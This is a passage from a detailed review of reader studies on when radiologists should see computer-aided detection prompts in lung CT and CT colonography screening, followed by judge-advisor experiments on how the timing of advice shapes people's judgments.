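Another option is never to show the radiologist the software's result. *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) simulated double reading with AI as an independent second reader. Sensitivity rose significantly without a loss of specificity. It also rose when radiologists used AI as support, especially among those who performed worse, which fits the gains Povyakalo and colleagues found for weaker readers. An independent AI reader cannot distract a radiologist during the search, but someone must still decide what to do when the two disagree, and that person will usually know what the software found.

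## Lung CT reader studies: second, concurrent and first reading

A chest CT scan divides the lungs into hundreds of thin slices. The reader scrolls through them looking for nodules, which may be only a few millimetres wide and can look like blood vessels in cross-section. Readers often miss nodules. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD shows limited sensitivity gains, finds nodules radiologists missed* (2005), 17 radiologists read 196 scans, and 2.9% of the nodules the software found were missed by all 17. Radiologists are also short of time. Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, put the workload of a British screening programme at about 187,500 scans a year, so saving one minute per scan would free about 3,100 hours.

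R2 Technology's lung software entered the American market under the same rule as its mammography product. FDA's *ImageChecker® CT CAD Software System* (2004) describes it as highlighting suspected nodules after a radiologist has reviewed the scan. Researchers soon asked whether the prompts could appear earlier. Because one scan can contain many nodules, researchers usually measure sensitivity as the share of nodules found and count false alarms per scan.

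### Second against concurrent reading

AuntMinnie reports that Florian Beyer and colleagues in Münster had four radiologists read 50 scans with a Siemens prototype. In concurrent reading, with prompts shown from the start, the radiologists found 68% of the nodules over 4 mm, the same share as without prompts. In second reading, they found 75%. Beyer thinks the prompts in concurrent reading helped the radiologists find some nodules, but they searched less thoroughly and missed others, so the two effects cancelled out.

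Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*, found no significant difference in accuracy between second and concurrent reading. Three experienced radiologists and three residents (radiologists in training) each read 50 scans both ways. Accuracy was 0.72 for second reading and 0.70 for concurrent, on a scale that roughly measures the chance that a reader rates a real nodule above a false finding.

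The averages hide some large differences between readers. Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues (2009), in *Computer-aided Detection (CAD) as Concurrent vs Second Reader for Lung Nodules*, give results for each reader, apparently from the same readings, on 72 nodules that experts thought needed action. Average sensitivity works out at 84% in second reading and 79% in concurrent reading, and two of the three residents account for nearly all of the gap. They found 68% and 78% of the nodules in second reading but 57% and 63% in concurrent reading. The resident whose sensitivity fell most was also the fastest of the six readers with concurrent prompts. These figures count only findings that a reader rated fairly highly, so some of the loss may reflect lower confidence rather than missed nodules.

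Two later studies used newer software. In *Performance and reading time of lung nodule identification on multidetector CT*, Hsu and colleagues (2021) tested a system that marks nodules and suppresses the blood vessels in the image. Six readers examined 150 scans containing 340 nodules of up to 10 mm. In *Comparison of two reader modes of computer-aided diagnosis in lung nodules*, Hu, Wang and colleagues tested a deep-learning product, InferRead CT Lung. Eight readers, from interns to experienced radiologists, examined 40 low-dose scans of patients with cancers elsewhere in the body. About 90% of the nodules were smaller than 4 mm.

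The table shows average sensitivity and seconds per scan. The Matsumoto row uses the 72 nodules needing action.

| Study | No prompts | Second reading | Concurrent reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beyer and colleagues | 68%, 294 s | 75%, 337 s | 68%, 274 s |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | – | 84%, 210 s | 79%, 132 s |
| Hsu and colleagues | 64%, 156 s | 82%, 197 s | 80%, 124 s |
| Hu and colleagues | 44%, 235 s | 67%, 294 s | 65%, 165 s |

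Second reading took between 23% and 78% longer than concurrent reading. Readers also found slightly more nodules with second reading in every study, though only Beyer's team found a statistically significant difference. Two smaller reports had similar results. In an early German study described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Lung computer aided detection makes further improvements*, two radiologists each found five percentage points more nodules in second reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader* reports that a team in Verona found higher sensitivity with second reading, but that readings took longer.

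Concurrent and second reading both tend to add false alarms. Hu and colleagues' readers made 2.7 false detections per scan without prompts and 4.1 with prompts in either order. In another study, reported by AuntMinnie, false positives rose from 0.44 per scan to 0.55 with concurrent reading and 0.65 with second reading. The AUC was almost identical in the two orders (0.809 and 0.811).

These extra findings matter in screening because many lead to repeat scans. In *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 11 studies of AI in lung screening and judged all of them to be at high risk of bias. Projecting from two studies that compared concurrent prompts with unaided reading, they estimate that for every million people screened, AI would find 150 to 750 more cancers and put 59,700 to 79,600 more people without cancer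 under surveillance. That is about 80 people for each extra cancer based on one study and about 530 based on the other.

### Why the results differ

The order of the sessions may explain part of the variation. Beyer's radiologists did second reading a median of 14 weeks after concurrent reading, and Hu and colleagues also left second reading until last, when their readers had already seen every scan twice. Any familiarity with the scans would have favoured second reading in both studies. Hsu's readers did the concurrent session last, which could have hidden a small disadvantage of concurrent reading. Matsumoto and colleagues balanced the order by having each reader start with one mode for half the scans and the other mode for the rest. Their comparison is therefore the fairest of the four, and the two residents still did worse with early prompts.

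The nodules also differed between the studies. Hu and colleagues' readers missed more than half of the nodules without software because most were tiny, so correct prompts could help a great deal in either order. Beyer's radiologists missed fewer, so searching a little less on their own could cancel the gain from prompts. But many tiny nodules are harmless, so a 20-point rise in sensitivity for them may benefit patients less than a seven-point rise for larger ones.

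Readers and software may overlap less in what they detect in lung CT than in mammography. Nair and colleagues suggest that radiologists are better at finding nodules near the outer lining of the lung, while software is better at finding those in central areas. That would help explain why prompts raised sensitivity much more in lung CT than in the British mammography trial, where readers and software tended to miss the same cancers.

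### Where the saved time comes from

Concurrent reading saves more time than the separate round of checking prompts takes in second reading. Hsu's readers took 156 seconds for an unaided first pass and another 41 to check the prompts, but only 124 seconds in total with concurrent prompts. If judging the prompts took 41 seconds in both cases, the rest of the concurrent reading took 83 seconds, 47% less than the unaided pass. The same calculation gives a reduction of 21% for Beyer's radiologists and 55% for Hu and colleagues' readers, although the latter figure compares separate sessions.

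These are upper estimates of how much searching the readers skipped. A reader who judges a prompt while scrolling past it does not have to scroll back to it later, and a nodule the software has already marked takes less time to find and record. In Hsu's study, removing the blood vessels from the image may also have let readers search equally well in less time. Still, Beyer's radiologists finished sooner than they did without prompts and found no more nodules, as one would expect if some of the saving came from a less careful search.

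The time saving may also disappear outside the laboratory. Geppert and colleagues cite two reader studies in which concurrent AI cut reading time from 160 to 86 seconds and from 132 to 98 seconds. But AuntMinnie describes a randomised comparison in which ten thoracic radiologists read the scans of 447 people with AI and those of 464 people without it, and were no faster with the software. According to ReachMD, a medical news outlet, they took 187 seconds with AI and 172 without (p = 0.23). They recommended a follow-up scan for 15.3% of people when they used AI and 7.4% when they did not. Recording more nodules may have taken up any time the prompts saved.

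In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pool the studies and estimate that, compared with unaided reading, second reading adds 78 seconds and concurrent reading saves 11. The estimate for concurrent reading combines only two studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of 499 seconds to a loss of 476, so it does not show whether concurrent reading saves time.

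### Radiographers' marks in place of software

People can also make the early marks. In the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, Nair and colleagues asked trained radiographers, the staff who take the scans, to mark nodules before a radiologist opened the scan. The radiologist accepted, rejected or corrected each mark and then searched for anything the radiographer had missed. Four radiologists read some of the 369 scans this way and others alone, switching methods after two months. The scans contained 694 nodules with a median diameter of 4.8 mm.

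| Radiologist | Sensitivity, alone / with marks | False positives per scan, alone / with marks | Minutes per scan, alone / with marks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 78.9% / 90.4% | 0.31 / 0.37 | 12.4 / 8.6 |
| B | 79.8% / 98.2% | 0.47 / 1.38 | 8.8 / 6.2 |
| C | 62.2% / 84.5% | 0.06 / 0.21 | 7.0 / 6.9 |
| D | 89.2% / 90.1% | 0.48 / 0.42 | 8.3 / 7.0 |

Sensitivity rose significantly for every radiologist except D, who already found the most nodules unaided. Radiologist B accounted for most of the increase in false positives. Nair and colleagues suspect that radiologists find it hard to reject a small spot once someone has marked it. If so, early marks carry this risk whether they come from software or a person.

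The result shows that marks available from the start can raise sensitivity and save time in real screening. This counts against the idea that early marks inevitably discourage as much searching as they make up for. It is weaker evidence about whether people treat human and machine marks differently, because the trial had no group with software prompts. The radiographers' marks were also fairly accurate, which left more time for searching. Radiologists rejected 0% to 20% of them, depending on the pair, whereas Nair and colleagues cite about four false positives per scan for CAD used to detect nodules this small.

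The explicit instruction to search again after checking the marks may have helped too. Some of the time was saved on data entry rather than searching, because the recorded times included entering nodules into the trial database, and a radiologist who agreed with a radiographer's entry could leave it unchanged. The times also excluded the radiographer's own reading, so the programme moved some of the work to other staff instead of removing it.

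### Nodules without a prompt

Unlike the mammography reanalysis by Alberdi and colleagues, these studies do not separate marked from unmarked nodules in their main results. Beyer's team did show one slice on which the software marked a nodule at the edge of the lung. Two of the four radiologists missed another nodule near the centre of the same slice with concurrent prompts, and one missed it in second reading.

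A further study by the Matsumoto group gives indirect evidence, because its software left many nodules unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read* (2010) reports that the Toshiba prototype found only about 60% of nodules, which would leave roughly 75 of the 187 without a prompt. Four radiologists reading low-dose scans still averaged an accuracy of 0.72 with concurrent prompts, 0.71 in second reading and 0.69 before the second-reading prompts appeared. Early prompts therefore did not cause a large net loss, although two radiologists did better in second reading and two in concurrent reading, by 0.05 or 0.06 each.

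The way researchers decide which nodules are real can also hide misses caused by the prompts. Hu and colleagues built their reference list from the findings of three senior radiologists who had read the scans with concurrent prompts. If the prompts led those radiologists to overlook an unmarked nodule, it would not be on the list, and the study could not count it as a miss for any reader.

### Software as the first reader

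Lung software can also sort scans before a person reads them. Screening is meant to identify people with a nodule large enough to need action, so the software must measure nodules as well as find them. In 2023, Gleeson and colleagues wrote that regulators had not yet licensed software for first reading, which they define as a radiologist checking only the AI's results.

Lancaster, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Outstanding negative prediction performance of solid pulmonary nodule volume AI*, tested how well software could do this sorting on 283 scans from a Moscow screening programme, with a nodule volume of 100 cubic millimetres as the dividing line. An expert consensus put 83 people above the line and 200 below. According to Hospital Healthcare's *Standalone AI reader could significantly reduce radiologist workload in lung cancer screening*, the software disagreed with the consensus in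 61 cases, more than any of five radiologists, who disagreed in 28 to 50. Most of the software's errors were cautious, with 53 people wrongly put above the line and eight wrongly put below.

If nobody had read the scans that the software placed below the line, 155 of the 283 (55%) would have gone unread. Eight of those, about 5%, had a nodule that the consensus put above the line. Lancaster and colleagues project a larger workload reduction of 77% to 87% for general screening, where many people have no nodules. In the British trial, a third of the scans showed none. But every person in the Moscow test set had at least one solid nodule, so the projection depends on nodule-free scans, which the study did not include.

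The sample has a more serious limitation for rule-out. Geppert and colleagues point out that the researchers selected people who were not diagnosed with lung cancer in the following two years. The eight errors were therefore not known cancers, and the study cannot show how many cancers the software would have discarded. Two members of the consensus panel were also among the readers compared with the software, which probably made the radiologists' results look better.

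Software can wrongly rule out a scan at this stage even after detecting a nodule. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, a Swedish study of women at high risk, counts it as an AI error when the software misses a nodule or underestimates its size enough to put it in a lower risk category. A radiologist reading with prompts could notice that a measurement looked wrong, but under rule-out nobody would read the scan.

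In another arrangement, a less specialised person reviews the software's findings before the radiologist does. AuntMinnie's *CAD cuts reading time for CT lung cancer screening* describes a Canadian project in which a technician accepted or rejected each finding and a radiologist then made a final review. Reading time fell for scans with at least one nodule. The safety of this arrangement depends on how much of the scan the radiologist still searches, because the technician's review cannot reliably replace that search. In a British study that Geppert and colleagues include, two radiographers with no experience of reporting chest CT found 71% of the nodules needing action when they used concurrent AI, whereas experienced radiologists without AI had found 91%.

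## CT colonography trials of three reading orders

CT colonography is a CT scan of the bowel that radiologists search for polyps, growths on the inner wall that can slowly turn into cancer. Patients clear the bowel beforehand with a special diet or laxatives, and many drink an iodine solution that makes leftover stool and fluid stand out on the scan. Staff inflate the bowel with gas and scan the patient twice, face up and face down. The radiologist scrolls through the slices or moves through a three-dimensional reconstruction, then refers patients with a suspicious polyp for colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Radiologists often ignore polyps of 5 mm or less because few become cancer.

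In several trials, the same radiologists read the same scans using more than one reading order. Other trials have tested a compromise in which the radiologist judges the prompts first and then quickly searches the rest of the bowel, much as radiologists did with radiographers' marks in the British lung trial.

### What the software marks

In *CT Colonography*, Iussich, Correale and colleagues (2013) tested software that looks for points on the bowel wall whose curvature falls within a set range. The software groups neighbouring points, scores each group and shows those that score above a threshold. *Automatic polyp detection and measurement with computed tomographic colonography* (Virmani, Lev-Toaff and Ciancibello, 2009) describes another product, which starts by picking out raised, convex regions.

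Folds in the bowel wall and lumps of stool bulge as polyps do, so the software can mark them by mistake. In the 2013 study, it averaged 19 false prompts per patient and gave 127 for one patient. The software may also miss a large flat mass if the surface is too broad and gently curved to fit the range set for polyps. In the same study, it marked 40 of 42 dome-shaped polyps but only 7 of 10 flat ones.

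Experienced radiologists rarely miss masses, which is a good reason to keep a human search. A human search helps less with small polyps that the software fails to mark, because radiologists often miss those too.

### Second and concurrent reading by the same radiologists

In *CT colonography* (2008), Taylor, Charman and colleagues had ten radiologists read 25 scans containing 69 polyps, 41 of them at least 6 mm across. Each radiologist read every scan once with second reading and once with concurrent reading, in random order, six weeks apart. The first pass of second reading served as the unaided reading.

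With second reading, the odds of detecting a polyp of at least 6 mm were 1.5 times the unaided odds, and with concurrent reading they were 1.3 times. A radiologist who found half of these polyps unaided would therefore find 60% with second reading and 57% with concurrent reading. When smaller polyps were included, the odds of detection with concurrent reading were 0.76 times those with second reading, which fell just short of statistical significance (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.01). According to AuntMinnie's *Concurrent CAD read yields greater VC efficiency, at a cost*, average reading times were 11 minutes unaided, 12 with concurrent reading and 15 with second reading.

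Taylor's team suspected that early prompts made radiologists rush through the unmarked bowel. They looked at polyps that radiologists had found unaided but missed in concurrent reading. The software had correctly marked 68% of these and left 32% unmarked. These figures alone give little support to the suspicion. If about 32% of all the polyps that radiologists found unaided were unmarked, then concurrent reading lost marked and unmarked polyps at the same rate. Radiologists also miss some polyps whenever they reread a scan, with or without software. Taylor's team suggests that radiologists missed correctly marked polyps because frequent false prompts led them to take the correct ones less seriously.

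Halligan, Mallett and colleagues (2011) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection*. Sixteen experienced radiologists read scans of 112 patients, half of whom had polyps, in three separate sessions: unaided, with second reading and with concurrent reading. The order was random, with at least a month between readings of the same scan. Because the unaided reading was separate, the measured gain from second reading already accounts for any drop in the quality of the first pass.

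With second reading, radiologists identified 7.0 percentage points more of the patients with polyps than they did unaided (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.8). With concurrent reading, they identified 4.5 points more (0.8 to 8.2). Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015) later reanalysed data from 102 of the 112 patients and published the average rates for each reading order in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*.

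| Measure | Unaided | Second reading | Concurrent reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients with any polyp identified | 57.5% | 64.4% | 62.1% |
| Patients with a polyp of 6 mm or more identified | 65.9% | 72.8% | 70.1% |
| Polyps of 6 mm or more found | 51.0% | 60.1% | 54.0% |
| Polyps of 5 mm or less found | 15.3% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| Specificity for any polyp | 91.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |

Readers found nearly the same percentage of tiny polyps with concurrent and second reading, but with second reading they found six percentage points more of the larger, more important polyps. In the trial by Taylor's team, by contrast, second reading had a bigger advantage when tiny polyps were included. Readers in both trials therefore found somewhat more polyps with second reading, but the trials differ on which polyps are missed with concurrent reading. The confidence intervals for the two orders in the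 larger trial also overlap widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

AuntMinnie's *Second-reader CAD improves VC sensitivity* reports that the software in this trial marked only 71% of the polyps of 6 mm or more and gave 13.6 false prompts per patient. Radiologists may therefore have missed more of the unmarked polyps when prompts appeared early, cancelling much of the prompts' benefit, or they may have rejected more of the correct prompts.

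Not every comparison favours second reading. Mang, Bogoni and colleagues (2014), in *CT colonography*, tested seven radiologists with moderate experience. Accuracy, measured by AUC for each segment of the bowel, rose from 0.781 unaided to 0.853 with second reading and 0.864 with concurrent reading. Concurrent reading was also faster than second reading. But the radiologists did concurrent reading last, at least four weeks after second reading, so practice or familiarity with the scans could explain the small difference in accuracy between the two.

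Other trials support second reading but did not compare it with concurrent reading. Boone and colleagues cite a trial by Dachman and colleagues (2010) in which 19 experienced radiologists benefited from second reading. AuntMinnie's *CAD helps detect smaller lesions on CT colonography* describes a study in which second reading raised sensitivity for growths of 6 to 9 mm from 65.4% to 76.9% and took 1.6 minutes longer. Specificity fell by less than one percentage point. All the additional growths found were adenomas, the type of polyp that can become cancer, and more than half had features that made them more dangerous.

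### Who gains from early prompts

Boone and colleagues also compared the 16 experienced radiologists with ten who had never read CT colonography before an earlier study. The ten were fully qualified and had prepared by reading a review article. Both groups read the same 102 scans, unaided and with the same prompts shown concurrently.

| Measure | Inexperienced, unaided / concurrent | Experienced, unaided / concurrent |
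|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, patients with any polyp | 39.1% / 53.2% | 57.5% / 62.1% |
| Specificity | 94.1% / 88.0% | 91.0% / 88.3% |
| Minutes per scan | 11.2 / 8.9 | 7.9 / 8.7 |

Early prompts helped the inexperienced radiologists about three times as much as the experienced ones, but even with prompts they identified fewer patients with polyps than the experienced group did without them. False findings in patients who had a real polyp elsewhere explain little of the gain, since Boone and colleagues counted only about four or five such patients per radiologist, with or without prompts.

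To weigh the extra detections against the extra false alarms, they calculated a net benefit:

Net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1 − p) / (W × p)

They set p, the share of people screened who have polyps, at 25%. They set W, the number of false alarms worth accepting to find one more patient with a polyp, at six, based on a survey of patients and health professionals. With these values, losing one point of specificity cancels half a point of sensitivity. The net benefit was 11.2 points for the inexperienced group and 3.2 for the experienced group, whose result was not statistically significant. With second reading, the experienced group's net benefit was 6.0 points.

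These results depend heavily on the assumed prevalence. If only 10% of people had polyps, each lost point of specificity would cancel 1.5 points of sensitivity. The net benefit would fall to about five points for the inexperienced group and half a point for the experienced group with concurrent reading. With second reading, the experienced group would still gain about four points. However, patients in the survey would have accepted 22 false alarms rather than six, and using their figure makes every result look better.

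The two groups took part in separate studies, which weakens the comparison. The inexperienced radiologists always read unaided first and returned two months later to read with prompts. By then they had each read 107 scans, so practice may explain some of their improvement and some of the time they saved. They also worked in a quiet room over one week with different viewing software, whereas the experienced group read in random order at their own workplaces.

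Boone and colleagues suggest that inexperienced radiologists read faster with prompts because they paid less attention to the unmarked bowel. The researchers expect second reading to help this group even more than concurrent reading does, but they did not test this.

### Prompts first, then a quick check

Iussich's team tested first-reader CAD followed by a quick scroll through the slices. The scroll is meant to find large flat or unusual growths, according to *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, the protocol for the screening trial that later used this method.

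In the 2013 study, three experienced radiologists read 155 scans both in this way and unaided, with at least six weeks between the two readings. With the software, they identified 77% of patients with polyps or masses of at least 6 mm, compared with 74% unaided. Specificity was 90% with the software and 94% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Reading times were almost the same, at 239 seconds with the software and 243 without it.

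The quick check took 53 of those seconds and found no real growths. The software had marked all ten masses in the set, so the study could not test the check's main purpose. The software left eight polyps unmarked, and no radiologist found any of them during the check. A quick look may therefore be enough for an obvious mass but too brief for a small polyp. Iussich and colleagues note that radiologists working unaided were also more likely to miss the unmarked polyps, so a longer search might not have found many of them.

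Iussich, Correale and colleagues ran a better test, reported in *Computer-Aided Detection for Computed Tomographic Colonography Screening* (2014), on 182 people whose stool tests had shown possible signs of cancer. All had CT colonography and a colonoscopy on the same day, and 93 had a cancer or an adenoma of at least 6 mm. One radiologist read each scan using second reading, and another looked at the prompts first and then quickly checked the scan.

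| Measure | Unaided first pass | Second reading | Prompts alone | Prompts, then quick check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity (93 patients) | 79.6% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 89.2% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 89.9% | 93.3% | 91.0% |
| All growths of 6 mm or more found | 65% | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Cancers found, of 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Seconds per scan | 318 | 496 | 261 | 378 |

Starting with the prompts was almost two minutes faster than second reading. It was slightly better for identifying patients with growths and slightly worse for finding individual growths, but neither difference was statistically significant.

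The check mattered more in this study. The software had not marked two of the 13 cancers, and radiologists found both during the check. They also identified four patients whom the prompts alone had missed, including one with a 33 mm cancer, but raised two more false alarms. They spent about 113 seconds on the check, more than twice as long as in the earlier study, so the result does not show that a very brief check is safe.

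The study had only three radiologists, and a different one read each scan in each order, so the gap between second reading and prompts first partly reflects which radiologist read which scans. The radiologists also knew that about half the patients had a growth, which could have made them check more carefully than they would in screening. The software's maker, im3D, partly funded the study and employed two of its authors.

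### The Italian screening trial

Northern Italian researchers then used this method in a randomised screening trial. In *Comparing CT colonography and flexible sigmoidoscopy*, Regge, Iussich and colleagues (2016) screened 2,595 people with CT and 2,673 with sigmoidoscopy, in which a doctor examines only the lower part of the bowel with a camera. Radiologists judged the prompts first, then quickly checked every CT scan.

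CT found cancer or an advanced adenoma (one that is large or has high-risk features) in 5.1% of people, compared with 4.8% for sigmoidoscopy. CT found them in about twice as many people in the upper bowel (2.7% against 1.3%), as expected, since it covers that whole area. It found them in fewer people in the lower bowel, which both tests cover (2.9% against 4.1%).

Regge and colleagues suggest that the new reading method, the mild bowel preparation and the difficulty of inflating the lower bowel may have contributed to that shortfall. The trial can't separate these explanations because no group had its scans read in another order. It also provides no direct count of the polyps that radiologists missed on CT, because only people with a positive scan had a colonoscopy. The trial shows that this reading order is practical in a screening programme, but the evidence for its accuracy still comes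 mainly from the two small earlier studies.

### How much time an extra detection costs

A rough calculation can compare reading time with missed polyps. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 80 have a growth of at least 6 mm that doctors would want to find. That rate is close to the one in the Italian trial, where CT found a cancer or an adenoma in 7.9% of people.

In the trial by Halligan and colleagues, radiologists identified 2.9 percentage points more of the patients with polyps this large with second reading than with concurrent reading. For 80 such patients, that is about two more. In Taylor's trial, second reading took 2.9 minutes longer per scan, or about 48 hours for 1,000 scans. Each additional patient identified would therefore take around 20 hours of radiologists' time. This estimate combines results from two trials with different radiologists and assumes the gains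 would be the same when far fewer people have polyps.

In the 2014 study by Iussich and colleagues, the quick check took about 31 hours per 1,000 scans. At the rate in that study, it would identify three or four more of the 80 patients. The check is a better use of time than it appears from those figures, because some of the growths it recovered were cancers. A polyp missed now may still be harmless at the next screen in five or ten years, but a cancer can't safely be left that long.

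Second reading took about 33 hours longer per 1,000 scans than judging the prompts first and then checking the scan, without clearly improving detection. On this evidence, a programme short of radiologists could reasonably start with the prompts, provided that the radiologist then searches the scan properly. If the aim is to find as many polyps as possible, second reading has the stronger evidence, because its advantage over unaided reading was shown in larger trials with more radiologists.

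The time savings may differ elsewhere. The three Italian radiologists took about four to five minutes to read a scan unaided, whereas *Single CT Appointment for Double Lung and Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a review, reports that an experienced radiologist takes an average of 30 minutes to read a screening scan. If most of that time is spent searching, a quick check could save much more time than it did in Italy.

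### Older software

All these trials used software that predates the spread of deep learning, and better software could change the trade-off. Fewer false prompts would save the most time when radiologists start with the prompts. In the 2013 Italian study, each extra prompt was associated with 5.3 more seconds of reading when radiologists worked this way. When they read the same scans unaided, reading time still rose by 1.6 seconds per prompt, presumably because scans with many prompts are harder to read. The difference is 3.7 seconds per prompt, so ten fewer prompts might save about 37 seconds, which is most of the time that radiologists in that study spent on the quick check.

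Software that marked more of the real polyps should narrow the gap between concurrent and second reading, unless radiologists searched less in response. In lung CT, Hu and colleagues found that readers using a deep-learning product still detected slightly more with second reading, but took much longer. Recent AI for CT colonography also addresses a different task. Grosu describes a tool that classifies polyps to help radiologists recommend treatment, which does not address when prompts for undetected polyps should appear.

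## Judge-advisor experiments: forming a judgment before seeing advice

A reader who sees a prompt late has usually already decided whether the image contains a target, and that decision may affect how the reader treats the prompt. Kunar's volunteers dismissed more of the correct prompts when they had answered before seeing them. Psychologists study the same problem using advice from other people. Their experiments rarely involve searching an image, but they can separate how advice changes a person's own judgment from how that judgment changes the person's use of advice. Reader studies usually mix these two effects.

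In a judge-advisor experiment, one person, the judge, must answer a question, and another, the advisor, suggests an answer. The advisor is usually an earlier participant whose answer appears on a screen, so the two never discuss the question. The judge makes the final decision, as a radiologist does with CAD. Showing the advice before the judge has stated a view resembles concurrent reading, while letting the judge answer first and then revise after seeing the advice resembles second reading.

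### How far advice moves a judge

When the judge answers first, researchers can measure the influence of the advice as the fraction of the distance towards it that the judge moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates 100, is advised 160 and settles on 118. The judge has moved 18 of the 60 points towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it. If the judge and advisor are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging cancels part of each person's error. Judges usually give advice less weight than this, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting.

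An average weight of 0.3 could mean that every judge moved 30% of the way towards the advice, or that 70% ignored it and 30% adopted it completely. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies and counted how often judges ignored the advice, compromised or adopted it outright. Compromise was the most common response overall, and outright adoption was rare. But the studies varied widely, and in some of them judges ignored the advice more often than they compromised. A radiologist can compromise when giving a suspicion score, but not when deciding whether to recall a patient.

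Researchers can't compute the weight of advice when the advice comes first, because they have no first estimate to compare with the final one. To measure the effect of early advice, they need a separate group of judges who answer before seeing it. Asking the same judge afterwards what they would have said alone doesn't work, because the advice can bias that answer too. Suppose the judge in the example would have said 100 but, after seeing the advice, reports 130 as an independent view and settles on 139. The formula again gives a weight of 0.3, even though the advice has moved the judge by 39 of the 60 points, or 65% of the way.

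### Advice before the judge's own answer

In *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) asked judges general knowledge questions with two possible answers. Each judge received answers from two advisors, who were earlier participants. Some judges saw these answers before giving their own, while others chose an answer first. Judges who saw the advice first were more overconfident, meaning their confidence exceeded their accuracy by more.

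Greater overconfidence can come from higher confidence, lower accuracy or both. Koehler and Beauregard (2006) point out in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* that Sniezek and Buckley's judges rated confidence in their own answers, and those answers could differ between the groups. Koehler and Beauregard therefore asked every judge to rate the advisor's answer instead.

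In the first experiment, 40 students acted as advisors and guessed the dates of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Each advisor's guesses went to two other students. One saw each guess before making their own guess, and the other saw it afterwards. Both then gave the probability that the true date lay within a range around the advisor's guess, such as 1910 to 1930 for a guess of 1920. The range was wider for older dates.

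Students who saw the advice first gave an average probability of 53.1% that the true date fell within the range, compared with 48.1% for those who guessed first. The order should not have mattered, because by then both groups had seen the same guesses about the same events. The true date fell within the range only 18.5% of the time.

Koehler and Beauregard call this an "illusion of confirmation". The advice shifts what the judge would have guessed, and the judge takes the agreement as a sign that the advisor is right. In a second experiment, they asked some students to rate how much the advice had influenced their guess. The most common rating was the maximum, but answering the question did not reduce the students' confidence in the advisor. The students knew they had used the advice but apparently underestimated how much.

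A third experiment with 88 students tested this explanation more directly. Each student gave an "own" estimate, which was supposed to ignore the advice, and then a final estimate that could use it. One group gave the "own" estimate before seeing the advice, and the other gave it afterward by imagining what they would have said without the advice. The table shows the average distance from the advisor's guess, calculated on a logarithmic scale so that a few very large gaps do not dominate the average.

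| Measure | "Own" estimate before advice | "Own" estimate after advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance of "own" estimate from advice | 57 years | 22 years |
| Distance of final estimate from advice | 22 years | 14 years |
| Apparent weight of advice | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Probability given to the range around the advice | 48.8% | 54.4% |

Students who saw the advice first could not reconstruct an independent view. Their "own" estimates were already as close to the advice as the other group's final estimates. The apparent weight of advice was slightly, but not significantly, lower in this group. That measure does not capture the influence of early advice because it starts from the student's "own" estimate, which the advice had already moved.

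When Koehler and Beauregard adjusted for how close each "own" estimate was to the advice, the difference in confidence between the groups almost disappeared. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since a student who finds a date plausible may both stay near it and trust it more. The effect was small compared with the students' overconfidence. Even those who guessed first gave the range a probability of nearly 50%, although it contained the true date for only 15 of the 100 events.

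A small effect of this kind could still change a decision in screening. In the earlier invented example, a missing prompt lowers a 5% suspicion of cancer to about 1.3%, still above the recall threshold of about 0.6%. But suppose knowing there is no prompt has already made the spot look more harmless to the reader. If the reader then treats the missing prompt as further evidence, they count it twice and lower the chance to about 0.3%, below the threshold. Koehler and Beauregard did not test missing advice, so whether readers make this mistake is an open question.

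### Judges who keep their first estimate

A judge who answers before seeing advice forms an independent view, but may then be reluctant to change it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods and paid them for accurate answers. In the first of three studies, some students saw the name of the food, gave an estimate, then saw five other people's estimates and could revise their own. A second group, described as "blindfolded", saw a letter in place of the food's name, so they could not form a view of their own and had to rely on six other people's estimates.

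The students who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. The advice still reduced their average error from 91.2 to 76.2 calories. The blindfolded students did better, with an average error of 66.0, and a simple average of the six available estimates did better still, with an error of about 55. Averaging two randomly chosen estimates would have given an error of 74.1, so the students who knew the food gained about as much from six estimates as they could have from two.

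This result is weaker evidence against answering first than it might seem, because students in the second study who knew the food never had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. They saw the food's name together with six estimates and gave only one answer.

| Study and procedure when students knew the food | Average error, food known | Average error, food hidden | Simple average of estimates |
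|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: estimate first, then advice | 76.2 | 66.0 | 55 |
| 2: food and advice together | 76.0 | 66.1 | 54 |
| 3: food and advice together | 78.2 | 63.9 | 57 |

Students who knew the food did almost equally badly whether they stated an estimate first or saw the advice straight away. Different students took part in the two studies, and those in the second received one more outside estimate, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that people can discount advice without first recording an answer. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think people form a view as soon as they know the question and then favour the advice closest to it. People know the reasons for their own view but not for anyone else's.

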